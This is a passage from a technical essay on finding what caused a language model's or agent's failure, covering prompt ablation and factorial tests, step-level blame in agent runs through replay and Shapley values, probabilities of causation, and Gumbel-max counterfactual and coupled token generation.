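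To test whether the citations were informative, they created FamilyTree, a set of questions about an invented family. Eleven models answered the questions from a written description of the family's marriages and parent-child relationships. When the researchers deleted the cited segments, ten of the models answered at most 5% of the questions correctly. With only the cited segments, every model answered every question correctly.

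They then planted factual errors in a description with 42 segments. The model cited 13 of the segments in its wrong answer, and delta debugging reduced the 13 to 7, which included the planted errors. The other segments in the set were presumably true statements that the model needed to reach the wrong answer. A minimal failing set can therefore include true statements, so someone still has to read it to find the errors.

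The second test involved a system at Amazon Web Services that compares contracts with the data staff have entered from them. The system kept reporting that matching account numbers were different. The model cited 21 of the 502 marked paragraphs in its input, and a search of 28 runs narrowed these to 3. One was an instruction that a "12-digit account ID should strictly match", which made no allowance for numbers with hyphens. The error disappeared after developers changed the instruction and added examples with hyphens.

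That correction is better evidence about the instruction than the search was. During the search, Zhu and colleagues wrote the beginning of the model's response, including only some of the citations, and let the model finish. Every paragraph stayed in the prompt, so those left out of the citations could still affect the answer. The search also narrowed 502 paragraphs to 21 using only the model's citations. If the shredder assistant drops the warning to save words but never cites the length limit, this method won't test the limit.

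For an intermittent failure, they scored each segment by how much more often the model cited it in failed runs than in successful ones:

score = (share of failed runs citing it) − (share of successful runs citing it)

The system sometimes extracted the wrong payment commitments from a contract, and the scores pointed to an instruction that didn't specify whether an amendment overrides the main contract. The developers clarified the instruction. Separately, the researchers gave the highest-scoring segments to Amazon Q Developer CLI, an AI coding tool, which proposed a correction. Without any correction, 10 runs produced three citation patterns, the most common of which appeared in 6 runs. With the tool's correction, all 10 runs had the same pattern and the right answer. The score is only a correlation. The researchers also treated the most common answer as correct, so if a model usually fails,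 the method would label its failures as correct and its correct answers as failures.

### Prompt-counterfactual explanations

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, search the prompt directly. Researchers already had a method for explaining the decisions of simpler systems by finding a small change to the input that would have altered the decision. For example, a bank's system might have approved a loan if the applicant had asked for $16,000 less. Goethals and colleagues identify four challenges in applying this method to language models, and a way to handle each:

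1. The output is open-ended text, not a single decision. They use a classifier to score a property of the text, such as whether it is toxic.
2. Older methods usually treat the input as an unordered collection of features, but the order and structure of a prompt matter. They let the user choose the units to test, such as words, sentences or whole documents.
3. The result depends on what replaces a removed part. They mainly replace it with underscores, so that the model can tell that something is missing.
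4. The same prompt can produce different outputs. They generate many outputs, combine the classifier's scores and check whether the result crosses a chosen threshold.

A prompt-counterfactual explanation is a set of units whose removal moves the score across the threshold, when removing only some of them would not. The algorithm first masks each unit alone. It then tries combinations of the units that were not enough by themselves, starting with the smallest combinations, until it finds five explanations or runs out of time.

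In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B wrote news articles from headlines, and a classifier judged each article's political leaning. Given a headline about Robert F. Kennedy Jr. challenging Trump to a debate, each model wrote right-leaning articles in 8 of 10 runs. Masking "RFK" reduced this to 3 of 10 for Llama. For OLMo, masking any one of five words, including "to", reduced it to 0 or 1 of 10.

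Ten runs is a small sample, but a drop from 8 to 1 is unlikely to be due to chance. Since "to" has no political content, the underscores themselves may have changed what OLMo wrote. If so, the algorithm would list almost any word as an explanation. A control edit, such as masking a word that should not matter, would measure this effect.

Goethals and colleagues used a control of this kind when they studied stories with a negative tone. The average negativity score was 0.39 for the original prompts, 0.28 after they paraphrased the sentences that the algorithm had identified, and 0.31 after they paraphrased the same number of random sentences. Most of the improvement therefore came from paraphrasing itself rather than from the choice of sentences.

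The stories also show why an evaluator may need to remove more than one unit at once. The average explanation contained just over two sentences. One prompt included the sentences "Any infringement on dog ownership is immoral" and "Any use of coercion against a person's dog is immoral". Masking both brought OLMo's negativity score from 0.99 to 0, but masking only one did not move the score across the threshold. An evaluator who removed one sentence at a time could have concluded that neither mattered.

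### Two lines that act together

Suppose the shredder prompt contains both "Keep replies under 50 words" and, further down, "Be brief". The assistant omits the warning 30% of the time with both lines and 15% of the time with neither. If either line is enough to raise the rate, the four possible prompts have these failure rates:

| | With "Be brief" | Without "Be brief" |
|---|---|---|
| With the 50-word limit | 30% | 30% |
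| Without the 50-word limit | 30% | 15% |

If either of two lines in an input is enough to produce a failure rate of 30%, an evaluator who removes one line at a time will see 30% each time and wrongly conclude that both are harmless. This is overdetermination, in which a failure has two or more causes and each is enough alone. Zhu and colleagues found a similar case with correct answers. When they deleted the segments that Llama 4 Maverick had cited, it still answered 23.3% of the questions correctly, because it found a longer route through the family tree.

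If the rate rises only when both lines are present, the results are different:

| | With "Be brief" | Without "Be brief" |
|---|---|---|
| With the 50-word limit | 30% | 15% |
| Without the 50-word limit | 15% | 15% |

Removing either line now lowers the failure rate from 30% to 15%, so each looks fully responsible. Removing both also lowers it only to 15%, but an evaluator who added the two effects would expect zero.

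Removing one line at a time never tests the prompt with both lines removed. In the first table, a rate of 30% for that prompt would have meant the lines were harmless. In the second, a rate of 0% would have meant each line added 15 points independently.

A factorial test includes every combination, which for two lines means all four prompts. The evaluator runs them in random order and calculates the interaction,

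I = r(both) − r(limit only) − r("Be brief" only) + r(neither)

where r is the failure rate. The interaction is −15 points if either line is enough, +15 if the increase requires both, and 0 if their effects simply add up. It combines four uncertain rates, so it takes more runs to estimate than a single difference. To detect an interaction of this size with 80% power, she needs about 264 runs of each prompt if either line is enough, and about 207 if the increase requires both. An average of each line's effect over the orders in which she could add the lines, known as its Shapley value, would be 7.5 points in both cases and so would not distinguish them.

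The number of prompts in a factorial test doubles with each extra line, so eight lines would require 256 prompts. An evaluator with a long prompt can first remove suspicious lines in groups, such as all the lines about length or tone. If removing a group lowers the failure rate but removing its lines one at a time doesn't, she can run a factorial test on that group.

A factorial test would also clarify the Claude Code case. Anthropic could run the prompt with and without the length limits, and with and without its other changes. If the limits did harm only in combination with those changes, the evaluation score would fall only in the version with both.

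The company might still want to know whether the 50-word limit is a cause of the 30% failure rate when "Be brief" would have been enough to produce that rate without it. Under the usual test, something is a cause if the outcome would have been different without it. Neither line meets this test, because removing either one alone leaves the rate at 30%. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation (whether one thing that happened caused another) that can handle such cases. Their account assumes that causes determine the outcome with certainty, so the outcome to explain here is the 30% failure rate, not the omission in a particular run.

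In Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition, something can be a cause if the outcome would depend on it under suitably changed circumstances. If "Be brief" were absent, removing the 50-word limit would lower the rate from 30% to 15%, so the limit counts as a cause. By the same reasoning, so does "Be brief". The definition restricts which changes are allowed so that irrelevant things don't count as causes.

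Halpern later proposed a version that allows other circumstances to be held only as they actually were. When either line is enough to raise the rate, this version counts the two lines together as the cause and each line as only part of it. When the increase requires both lines, removing either one lowers the rate, so the earlier and later versions both count each line as a cause. The later version is more useful for repairing the prompt, because the company could lower the rate by deleting any cause it identifies. If either line is enough, the company has to delete both.

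## Finding the responsible step in an agent's run

An evaluator can remove a line from a prompt and keep the rest the same. In an agent's run, changing one step can change everything after it, because each thing the agent does becomes part of its next input.

Suppose the shredder company lets its assistant look up orders and issue refunds. Customers can return a machine within 30 days. A customer who bought his shredder 45 days ago asks for his money back, and the agent takes four steps:

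1. It looks up the order, and the tool returns the date of purchase.
2. It writes a note that the order qualifies for a refund.
3. It issues the refund.
4. It tells the customer that the money is on its way.

The company lost its money at step 3, but the agent had already gone wrong at step 2. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that in longer runs, the consequences of a bad decision may only appear many steps later.

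Let sₖ be the model's whole input at step k, including the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all earlier messages. The model draws an action aₖ, and the tool returns a result oₖ. The next input is then

sₖ₊₁ = (sₖ, aₖ, oₖ)

Changing the action at step 2 changes the input at every later step. The model also samples each action at random, so a rerun from step 2 can end differently even if the evaluator changes nothing.

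### Asking a model to read the transcript

The simplest approach is to give the transcript to another model and ask where the run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark to test this. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents take turns working on a task.

The benchmark asks for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ᵗ⁾ be the same run with the mistake at step t corrected. A mistake at step t is decisive if

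Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

and the benchmark uses the smallest such t. The definition also adjusts the actions after step t so that they are correct. Read literally, this makes the first mistake in almost any run decisive, since an agent that does everything right from then on will usually succeed.

Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs. Each was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, and they settled these cases by discussion. Their procedure didn't include rerunning the agents with the mistake corrected, so the labels are expert opinions about what would have happened.

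With GPT-4o as the judge, the most accurate method had the model read one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it noticed. This method found the labelled step 14.2% of the time, averaged over two types of system and over tests with and without the correct answer to the task. A random guess would have been right about 12% of the time.

A step's position alone is also informative. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, calculated how often an evaluator would be right if she always named the first, middle or last step without reading the run. The best of these rules identifies the responsible step in 16% of Who&When's short runs and 12% of its long ones, an average of about the same 14%.

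Later results are better. *ReCast* (2026) reports tests of the step-by-step method with three newer models. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) added more structure by having a model map which steps depended on which others, write corrected versions of the steps, and predict how the run would then have ended.

| Method | Short runs (up to 10 steps) | Long runs (5 to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
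| Best fixed position | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 15% to 26% | 7% to 9% |
| Newer models, step by step | 30% to 32% | 17% to 21% |
| DCFA, best model for each | 53% | 24% |

For the long runs, the best published accuracy that Naagarajan and Streif list is slightly higher, at 28%. So even the best methods disagree with the experts on almost half of the short runs and most of the long ones. DCFA's predictions also can't replace reruns, because a model only predicts how the corrected run would go, without executing it.

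A judge's answer may still narrow the search. In *DeFA* (2026), one step-by-step judge named the exact step in 27% of the runs and came within three steps of it in 61%. But a range of three steps either way can cover seven steps, most of a ten-step run.

### Runs without a decisive step

Some failures have no single responsible step. Naagarajan and Streif studied τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated airline or shop customer and the final state of a database determines success. They looked for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs by a small Llama model (11%) contained such a change. In most of the others, the agent stopped or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible.

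For these runs, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end. On one set of shop tasks, always choosing the last step was right 96% of the time. Among failures where replay could confirm a responsible step, the same rule was little better than chance.

The share of failures with such a step depends on the agent and the task. For the Llama model, it was 2% on shop tasks and 36% on airline tasks. For GPT-4.1, on a newer version of the benchmark, it was 63% on shop tasks and 87% on telephone support tasks.

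A judge may also disagree with the label because it defines the decisive step differently. On one set of airline tasks, a Mistral model agreed with the labels 41% of the time. Its agreement rose to 85% when the researchers told it that, if the agent had simply stopped, the decisive step was the point where the agent gave up. An evaluator therefore needs to choose whether to look for the agent's first mistake, the last point where it could have recovered, or the point where the failure became more likely.

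### Replaying the run from one step

Rerunning the agent provides more direct evidence than reading a record of its run. Shah's tool, Causal Agent Replay, restores the exact input at a chosen step, makes one change and lets the agent continue. It repeats this K times and reports the failure rate with a confidence interval. Because a hosted model's output can vary even without random sampling, the tool also reports how often a replayed action matches the original.

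The tool offers five changes. In the refund case, an evaluator could use them as follows.

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Draw the decision again | Let the agent decide again at step 2, from the same input |
| Force an action | Make the agent read the returns policy at step 2 |
| Replace a tool result | Give a purchase date 10 days ago at step 1 |
| Edit the history | Delete the customer's remark that a friend got a late refund |
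| Change the model | Let a different model take over from step 2 |

Each change tests a different causal contrast, so the evaluator has to measure an outcome that suits it. If she replaces the purchase date, she should count how often the agent issues a refund, not how often it fails, because a refund would be correct 10 days after purchase. If the agent issues refunds equally often for both dates, the date is not affecting its decision.

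*AgentCheck* (2026) describes software that sits between an agent and its tools and alters the results they return. In tests of five agent set-ups, the average pass rate was 92% when the fault was in running the tool but 48% when it was in the quality of the data. A plausible but wrong date may therefore be more dangerous than an error message.

### The latest step that matters

Shah looks for the responsible step by resampling each of the agent's decisions in turn. Earlier steps stay fixed, but the agent also has to make all its later decisions again, so an irrelevant early step can look important.

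Suppose that 40% of the time, the agent wrongly decides at step 2 that the order qualifies, and that it then always issues the refund. Rerunning the agent from step 2 lowers the failure rate from 100% in the original run to 40%. Rerunning it from step 1 also gives 40%, even though the lookup was fine, because the agent then repeats step 2 as well, so we can't identify the responsible step from the size of the effect.

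Shah's solution is to blame the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Drawing step 3 again makes no difference, since the agent always follows its note, so the rule correctly picks step 2. The rule also found the right step in a small three-step simulation in which the middle step determined the outcome.

The rule is less reliable if the agent has a small chance of recovering later. Suppose it makes the mistake at step 2 half the time, but in 20% of those cases it notices the mistake before paying. The overall failure rate is still 0.5 × 0.8 = 40%.

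| Rerun starts at | Failure rate if the agent never rechecks | Failure rate if it sometimes rechecks |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1, look up the order | 40% | 40% |
| Step 2, decide | 40% | 40% |
| Step 3, issue the refund | 100% | 80% |
| Step 4, tell the customer | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, drawing step 3 again has a real effect. Whether the rule picks it depends on how many reruns the evaluator does, even though the agent behaves the same way. Shah uses a bootstrap interval for the difference from the original run. With the usual percentile version, this interval excludes zero once at least four reruns succeed. With 10 reruns from step 3, that happens about 12% of the time, so the rule will usually pick step 2. With 50 reruns, it happens more than 99% of the time, so the rule will almost always pick step 3.

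The rule therefore finds the last detectable chance to avoid the failure, which may not be where the agent made its mistake. An evaluator who wants to know where the failure became likely can compare successive starting points. If fₖ is the failure rate of reruns that start at step k, the original decision at step k raised the failure rate by

fₖ₊₁ − fₖ

With the recheck, this is 40 points for step 2, 20 points for step 3 and zero for the other two. These add up to the 60-point difference between the 40% failure rate of a full rerun and the 100% of the original run. More reruns make these estimates more precise but don't systematically move the blame to a later step. About 20 reruns from each of steps 2 and 3 would be enough to tell 40% from 80%, based on the formula for comparing two failure rates.

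### Dividing responsibility between steps

Comparing successive steps can divide responsibility misleadingly when two decisions cause a failure together. Shah tested a synthetic three-step run that fails only if the first two steps both go wrong. His exact total of 0.91 implies that each of those two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when drawn again.

Let v(S) be the failure rate when the steps in S keep their original actions and the agent resamples its actions at the other steps. With neither of the two decisions fixed, the failure rate is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. With one fixed at its original bad action, it is 0.3, and with both fixed, it is 1. The credit each decision gets therefore depends on which one the evaluator fixes first.

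| Order of fixing | Rise from the first decision | Rise from the second decision |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 |
| Second, then first | 1 − 0.30 = 0.70 | 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21 |
| Average | 0.455 | 0.455 |

This average is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For step i it is

φᵢ = average over all orders of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where S contains the steps that come before i in the order. The third step adds nothing in any order, so its value is zero, and the other two share the total of 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 equally.

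Causal Agent Replay estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two decisions and about zero for the third step. The three estimates add up to 0.909 before rounding. The even split between the two decisions is more informative than the total, because Shapley values always add up to v(all steps) − v(no steps). A method could therefore get the total right and still divide it wrongly.

Looking at single steps would have been misleading here. Resampling the first decision also resamples the second, and lowers the failure rate from 1 to 0.09, an effect of 0.91. Resampling only the second lowers it from 1 to 0.3, an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to far more than the total, and the latest-step rule would blame only the second decision.

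As with two lines in a prompt, you can't tell from equal Shapley values whether either decision alone was enough to cause the failure. A long run has too many possible orders of decisions to test, so the tool samples orders at random, pairs each with its reverse to reduce noise, and stops when it reaches a spending limit.

Another difficulty with real agents is that, to calculate v(S), the tool may have to keep a late action while redrawing an earlier one. If the agent now looks up a different order at step 1, the original note at step 2 may no longer make sense. The model would be responding to a conversation it would never have produced, and its failure rate there may reveal little about the original run. This problem doesn't arise in a synthetic model, where any combination of steps is meaningful.

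Causal Agent Replay is a preprint by a single author, and its accuracy tests used only synthetic models whose causes he had built in. These tests show that the calculations work in simple cases, but not how often the tool would find the right step in a real agent's run.

### Blaming a step because a correction works

Another approach is to correct a step and see whether the run then succeeds. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, have a model propose K small corrections to each step of a failed run. Their "Causal Responsibility Score" for a step is

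CRS = 1 if at least one of the K corrected versions leads to success, and 0 otherwise

With K = 3, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%) across school maths problems, programming tasks, difficult web searches and medical questions that required browsing.

As with edits to a prompt, a useless correction can appear to work by chance. If an unchanged rerun fails 70% of the time, the probability that at least one of K useless corrections appears to work is 1 − 0.7ᴷ.

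| Reruns | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 5 | 83% |
| 10 | 97% |

If this were true at every step of a ten-step run, the evaluator would blame six or seven steps on average after three useless corrections per step.

The proper control is to keep the original step and rerun everything after it. If the run succeeds 30% of the time with the original step and 60% with the corrected one, the correction helps. The evaluator needs about 40 reruns of each version to detect a difference of that size with 80% power.

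Bonagiri and colleagues don't report such a control. Their simplest baseline is a single attempt by the model, which they give a repair rate of 0% by definition. A second attempt would probably have solved some of the failed problems, especially in maths, where the agent ran at a temperature of 0.7.

The researchers didn't rerun the agent for most of the tasks. They ran the corrected code for the programming tasks, but according to their description of the experiments, a model predicted the outcomes for the other three sets. They checked 30 repairs from each of the two browsing sets by hand. Excluding unclear cases, they agreed with the model on 20 of 22 web searches and 25 of 29 medical questions. This suggests that most of the repaired answers were right, but it can't show that the corrections were responsible.

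Their results also suggest that the score often fails to single out one step. In a further test with five corrections per step, at least two corrections succeeded for 615 of the 825 steps in the maths runs. That is about six steps per run, although the paper says only one to three steps count as responsible in many failed runs. Some of these successes may be due to chance, and some to corrections that solve the problem wherever the model inserts them.

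The model had an unusual opportunity to do that, because the researchers included the correct answer in its instructions and told it not to use the answer directly. When they removed the answer, the share of successful corrections fell from 63% to 41% for web searches and from 65% to 59% for medical questions. It hardly changed for maths and rose from 54% to 61% for programming. Some of the web search corrections therefore probably worked because they gave the agent information it hadn't found.

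Even a correction that reliably works doesn't prove that the original step was a mistake. In the refund case, the evaluator could "correct" step 1 by adding "This order is too old for a refund". The agent would then refuse the refund, although nothing was wrong with the original lookup. The original lookup did cause the refund relative to a lookup with this warning, but a developer who searched step 1 for the error wouldn't find it there.

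Bonagiri and colleagues also report a precision of 68% to 84% for their score, defined as the share of blamed steps for which at least one correction succeeds. But the method blames a step only if a correction succeeds, so precision should always be 100%. The lower figures may come from a second round of corrections. Whatever the explanation, the measure doesn't compare the blamed steps with independent knowledge of where the mistakes were.

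*AgenTracer* (2025) inserts a mistake into a successful run and, if the run then fails, labels that mistake as the decisive error. It also corrects steps in failed runs. It uses more than 2,000 labelled runs from both sources to train a model with 8 billion parameters to find the responsible step.

An inserted mistake is easier to interpret than a repair because the evaluator knows exactly what she added. But if the agent reruns its later steps, one of those could cause the failure instead, so she should also rerun them without the inserted mistake and compare the failure rates. Inserted mistakes may be more obvious than the ones agents make themselves, so a model that finds them may do worse on ordinary failures.

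### Tools with real effects

All of these methods are harder to use when an agent's actions have real effects. Rerunning the refund case 50 times from step 3 could send the customer 40 more refunds. Shah excludes tools with real effects and uses simulated ones in his demonstrations.

The transcript may also not be enough to restore the original situation. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that some of the relevant state may be hidden, some actions are irreversible, and outside services change. For example, if the company has updated its order database since the failure, the same lookup may return something else. Liu and Li conclude that an exact comparison requires the random seeds and a saved copy of the environment as well as the transcript.

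Replaying recorded tool results avoids real effects, but it works only while the agent makes the same calls as in the original run. If the agent checks the returns policy at step 2, which it didn't do originally, there is no recorded result to give it. A test copy of the order system can handle new calls, and the evaluator can reset it before each rerun. If she has enough records to compare, she should first check that unchanged reruns in the copy fail about as often as runs on the real system.

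Without a test copy, she can still study a single decision by stopping the agent before the tool runs. For the refund, she could restore the input at step 3, sample the next action 50 times and count how often the agent calls the refund tool. This works because the call itself is the failure, but it wouldn't work for an action that only turns out to be wrong several steps later.

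## Whether the input caused one particular failure

Replies to one customer's question omit the warning 15% of the time without the line "Keep replies under 50 words" and 30% of the time with it, so the reply in run 17 might have omitted the warning even without the line. The customer cut his hand after reading that reply and wants to know how likely it is that the line caused the omission.

### Necessity and sufficiency

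Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that first appeared in 2000, work with two probabilities that fit this situation. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that a run which failed with x would have succeeded with x′. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that a run which succeeded with x′ would have failed with x. For runs on inputs that the evaluator assigned at random, these are

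PN = P( Y(x′) = 0 | Y(x) = 1 )

PS = P( Y(x) = 1 | Y(x′) = 0 )

PN matters to the customer who cut his hand, while PS matters to a customer who got the warning under the old prompt and wonders whether the new prompt would have left it out.

Each occasion belongs to one of four groups, depending on what would happen with each prompt. The table shows three ways the occasions could be divided among the groups, all of which fit the evaluator's results.

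| | Most overlap | Independent | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits the warning with either prompt | 15% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Omits it only with the line | 15% | 25.5% | 30% |
| Omits it only without the line | 0% | 10.5% | 15% |
| Includes it with either prompt | 70% | 59.5% | 55% |
| Omission rate with the line | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Omission rate without the line | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| PN | 50% | 85% | 100% |

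The first group can't exceed 15%, because all its members omit the warning without the line. So at least half of the 30% that fail with the line must fail only with the line. If p₁ is the failure rate with x and p₀ the failure rate with x′, Tian and Pearl's bounds are

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ PN ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁

max(0, p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀) ≤ PS ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

For the shredder company, PN is at least (0.30 − 0.15)/0.30 = 50% and at most 0.30/0.30 = 100%. PS is between 18% and 35%.

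The upper limit on PN drops below 100% only when failures are so common that some runs must be ones that would fail with or without the line. If 95% of runs failed with the line and 60% without it, at least 55% would fail either way, and PN would be between 37% and 42%.

When x raises the failure rate, the lower limit on PN equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, p₁/p₀. According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often used a relative risk above 2 as a test of legal responsibility, because PN must then be above 50%. PN can also be above 50% when the relative risk is below 2, so the test can miss some of these cases. The shredder company's relative risk is exactly 2.

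### Why more runs don't narrow the range

With 200 runs of each prompt, the lower limit of 50% is an estimate, with a 95% interval of about 26% to 66%. With 20,000 runs of each, the interval would shrink to about 48% to 52%, but the upper limit would still be 100%. More runs would not show which of the table's three columns is correct, because each run uses only one prompt and all three columns imply the same failure rates. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow their bounds without a further assumption or another kind of data.

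One such assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, is that the line never prevents an omission. The third group is then empty and PN is exactly 50%. But the line might prevent some omissions while causing others, and we can't rule this out from the two failure rates.

Other recorded facts about each case, called covariates, can narrow the bounds, as Kuroki (2012) shows in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*. Suppose half of the shredder company's requests go to each of two types of server, and the evaluator has recorded which type handled each run.

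| Server | Failure rate with the line | Failure rate without it | PN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 50% | 10% | 80% to 100% |
| Type B | 10% | 20% | 0% to 100% |
| Both | 30% | 15% | 67% to 100% |

If run 17 went to a type A server, the line was probably necessary for its failure. If it went to type B, the evaluator can say nothing about whether the line was necessary. The range for all failures has also narrowed, from 50–100% to 67–100%, although the overall failure rates are the same as before. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) explains that knowing how the variables affect each other can also narrow the range.

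In medicine, data on patients who chose their own treatment can supply the missing information. Tian and Pearl imagine a lawsuit over the death of Mr A, who chose to take a drug. In a trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 died without it, so PN is at least 12.5%. Outside the trial, 2 of 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of 1,000 who avoided it. The trial implies that 1.4% of all patients would die without the drug. The 28 deaths among those who avoided it already make up 1.4% of the 2,000 patients outside the trial, so nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and PN for Mr A is 100%.

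This works because the patients' choices were related to their health. A language model doesn't choose its system prompt, so the shredder company's ordinary logs contain no equivalent clue.

### Reusing the random numbers

Nobody can go back and give a patient a different treatment on the same occasion. An evaluator can come closer to this with a language model by changing the input and reusing the random numbers that the computer generated to sample each token.

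The Gumbel-max method makes this possible. For every token t in the vocabulary, the software draws a random number g(t) from a particular distribution, the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the largest value of

log P(t | x, earlier tokens) + g(t)

This selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, so the failure rate doesn't change. But it separates the probabilities, which depend on the input, from the random numbers, which don't.

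Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use the method to work out what a model would have written. Applied to a changed prompt, the procedure is:

1. During the original run, save the state of the random number generator at each token.
2. Change the input and compute the model's new probabilities for the first token.
3. Recreate the original random numbers, add them to the logarithms of the new probabilities, and pick the token with the largest total.
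4. Append that token and repeat, using the random numbers saved for the next position.

Saving the generator's state takes far less memory than saving a random number for every word in the vocabulary at every position. If the evaluator changes only the prompt, she can reproduce the same random numbers by restarting the generator with the same seed. To continue from a word she changed halfway through the reply, she needs the state saved at that point, because a restarted generator would supply the numbers used at the beginning of the reply.

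Suppose the first token decides whether the reply gives the warning. Replies that start with "Unplug" give it, and replies that start with "Open" omit it. Let D be g("Open") − g("Unplug"). The software picks "Open" when D is greater than the logarithm of P("Unplug")/P("Open").

| Prompt | P("Open") | P("Unplug") | Omits the warning if |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the line | 0.30 | 0.70 | D > 0.85 |
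| Without the line | 0.15 | 0.85 | D > 1.73 |

Run 17 failed, so its D was above 0.85. If D was 1.2, the reply would have included the warning without the line. If D was 2, it would have omitted the warning anyway. An evaluator who saved the random numbers can look up D and get a definite answer. If she didn't save them, the best she can do is a probability:

P(D > 1.73 | D > 0.85) = 0.15/0.30 = 50%

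So half of the failures would have happened anyway, and PN is 50%.

This is the lowest value the bounds allow, and it follows from a property of the method that Oberst and Sontag (2019) call counterfactual stability in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Changing the input can change the outcome from i to j only if it multiplies the probability of j by more than it multiplies the probability of i. Removing the line makes "Unplug" more likely and "Open" less likely, so it can turn an omission into a warning but never the reverse. With only two outcomes, stability therefore implies monotonicity, so the method assumes monotonicity even though the evaluator could not check it.

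In a longer reply, stability applies to each choice of token but not to the whole reply. Once the two replies differ by one word, the model computes later probabilities from different text, so the line may prevent some omissions. The evaluator could replay all 60 failures without the line and measure what share now include the warning. Apart from sampling error, that share would be between 50% and 100%.

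### Experiments with replayed text

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about Captain Lyra, who finds a magical island and ends up alone and full of regret. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. When they reused the original random numbers, the next sentence stayed the same, but the captain now wished for her lost love to return, and the story ended happily. Changing a name can therefore alter the plot even when the random numbers are the same.

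They also replaced single tokens in replies to 2,000 questions. On both models they tested, the regenerated text was closer to the original when they reused the random numbers, which is what stability should produce. This result doesn't show that the model "would have" written that text in any sense beyond the method's own definition.

Often nobody saved the random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to draw plausible ones afterwards. At each position in the observed text, the method draws a score for the token that appeared, then draws scores for all the other tokens on the condition that they are lower. Subtracting the model's original scores leaves a set of random numbers that would have produced the text. An evaluator can draw many such sets and rerun the model on the changed input with each one to see how often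 the failure disappears. The method requires the model's probability for every token in the vocabulary, which many commercial services don't provide.

Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to study changes to the model rather than the prompt. In one case, they edited GPT2-XL to place the Louvre in Rome and then replayed 75 sentences that had placed it in Paris. Only 54.6% of the new sentences mentioned Rome, and many changed in other ways too. They also replayed sentences that began with words from Wikipedia and had nothing to do with the edit, and these changed by about 10% to 15% in edit distance. The researchers treat such changes as side effects of the edit, although how much a sentence changes also depends on the method of reusing the random numbers.

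### Coupled generation

Reusing random numbers is also a way to compare failure rates with fewer runs. In coupled generation, the evaluator runs both inputs with the same random numbers, so that good or bad luck affects both. Each input keeps its own failure rate, and the expected difference stays the same. If U is one set of random numbers and U′ is another, then

Var[Y(x, U) − Y(x′, U′)] = Var[Y(x, U) − Y(x′, U)] + 2 Cov[Y(x, U), Y(x′, U)]

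Coupling therefore reduces the variance if the two inputs tend to fail together. In the one-token shredder example, the variance falls from 0.3375 to 0.1275. The evaluator would need about 45 pairs of runs to detect the difference between 30% and 15% with 80% power, instead of 118 independent runs of each prompt.

In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues derived this formula for comparing two models on the same questions. They tested it on multiple-choice questions about computer science, using Llama models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. With coupling, they needed 40% fewer samples to estimate the difference in accuracy to within about 3.4 percentage points. For more similar models, such as versions that store their parameters with different precision, they needed up to 75% fewer. For very different models,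 coupling made almost no difference to the number of samples because the models' scores were uncorrelated. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) found the same dependence on correlation in an economic simulation.

The evaluator should use the same seed for both halves of a pair but a new seed for each pair. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports that when a Qwen model answered a whole set of multiple-choice questions with one seed, the random numbers favoured the same answer letters throughout. Across repeated passes, the share of answers going to each letter varied 11.8 times as much as it would have if the answers had been unrelated.

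Coupling preserves the difference between two averages, but it can change other statistics. The two shredder prompts would give different outcomes 36% of the time with independent runs, but 15% of the time with coupled runs in the one-token case. Coupling can also change rankings. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge pairs of replies from six models, Llama 8B tied for first place with a compressed version of itself under independent generation, but came first alone under coupled generation. An evaluator who reports a flip rate or a win rate therefore needs to say whether the runs were coupled.

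### Treating the counterfactual as a fresh run

Beckers disputes the idea that the random numbers belong in the question at all. If sampling is real chance, a run with the old prompt would have involved new draws, and the failure with the new prompt carries no information about how they would have come out. The counterfactual is then just a fresh run on the changed input:

P( Y(x′) = 0 | Y(x) = 1 ) = P( Y(x′) = 0 ) = 85%

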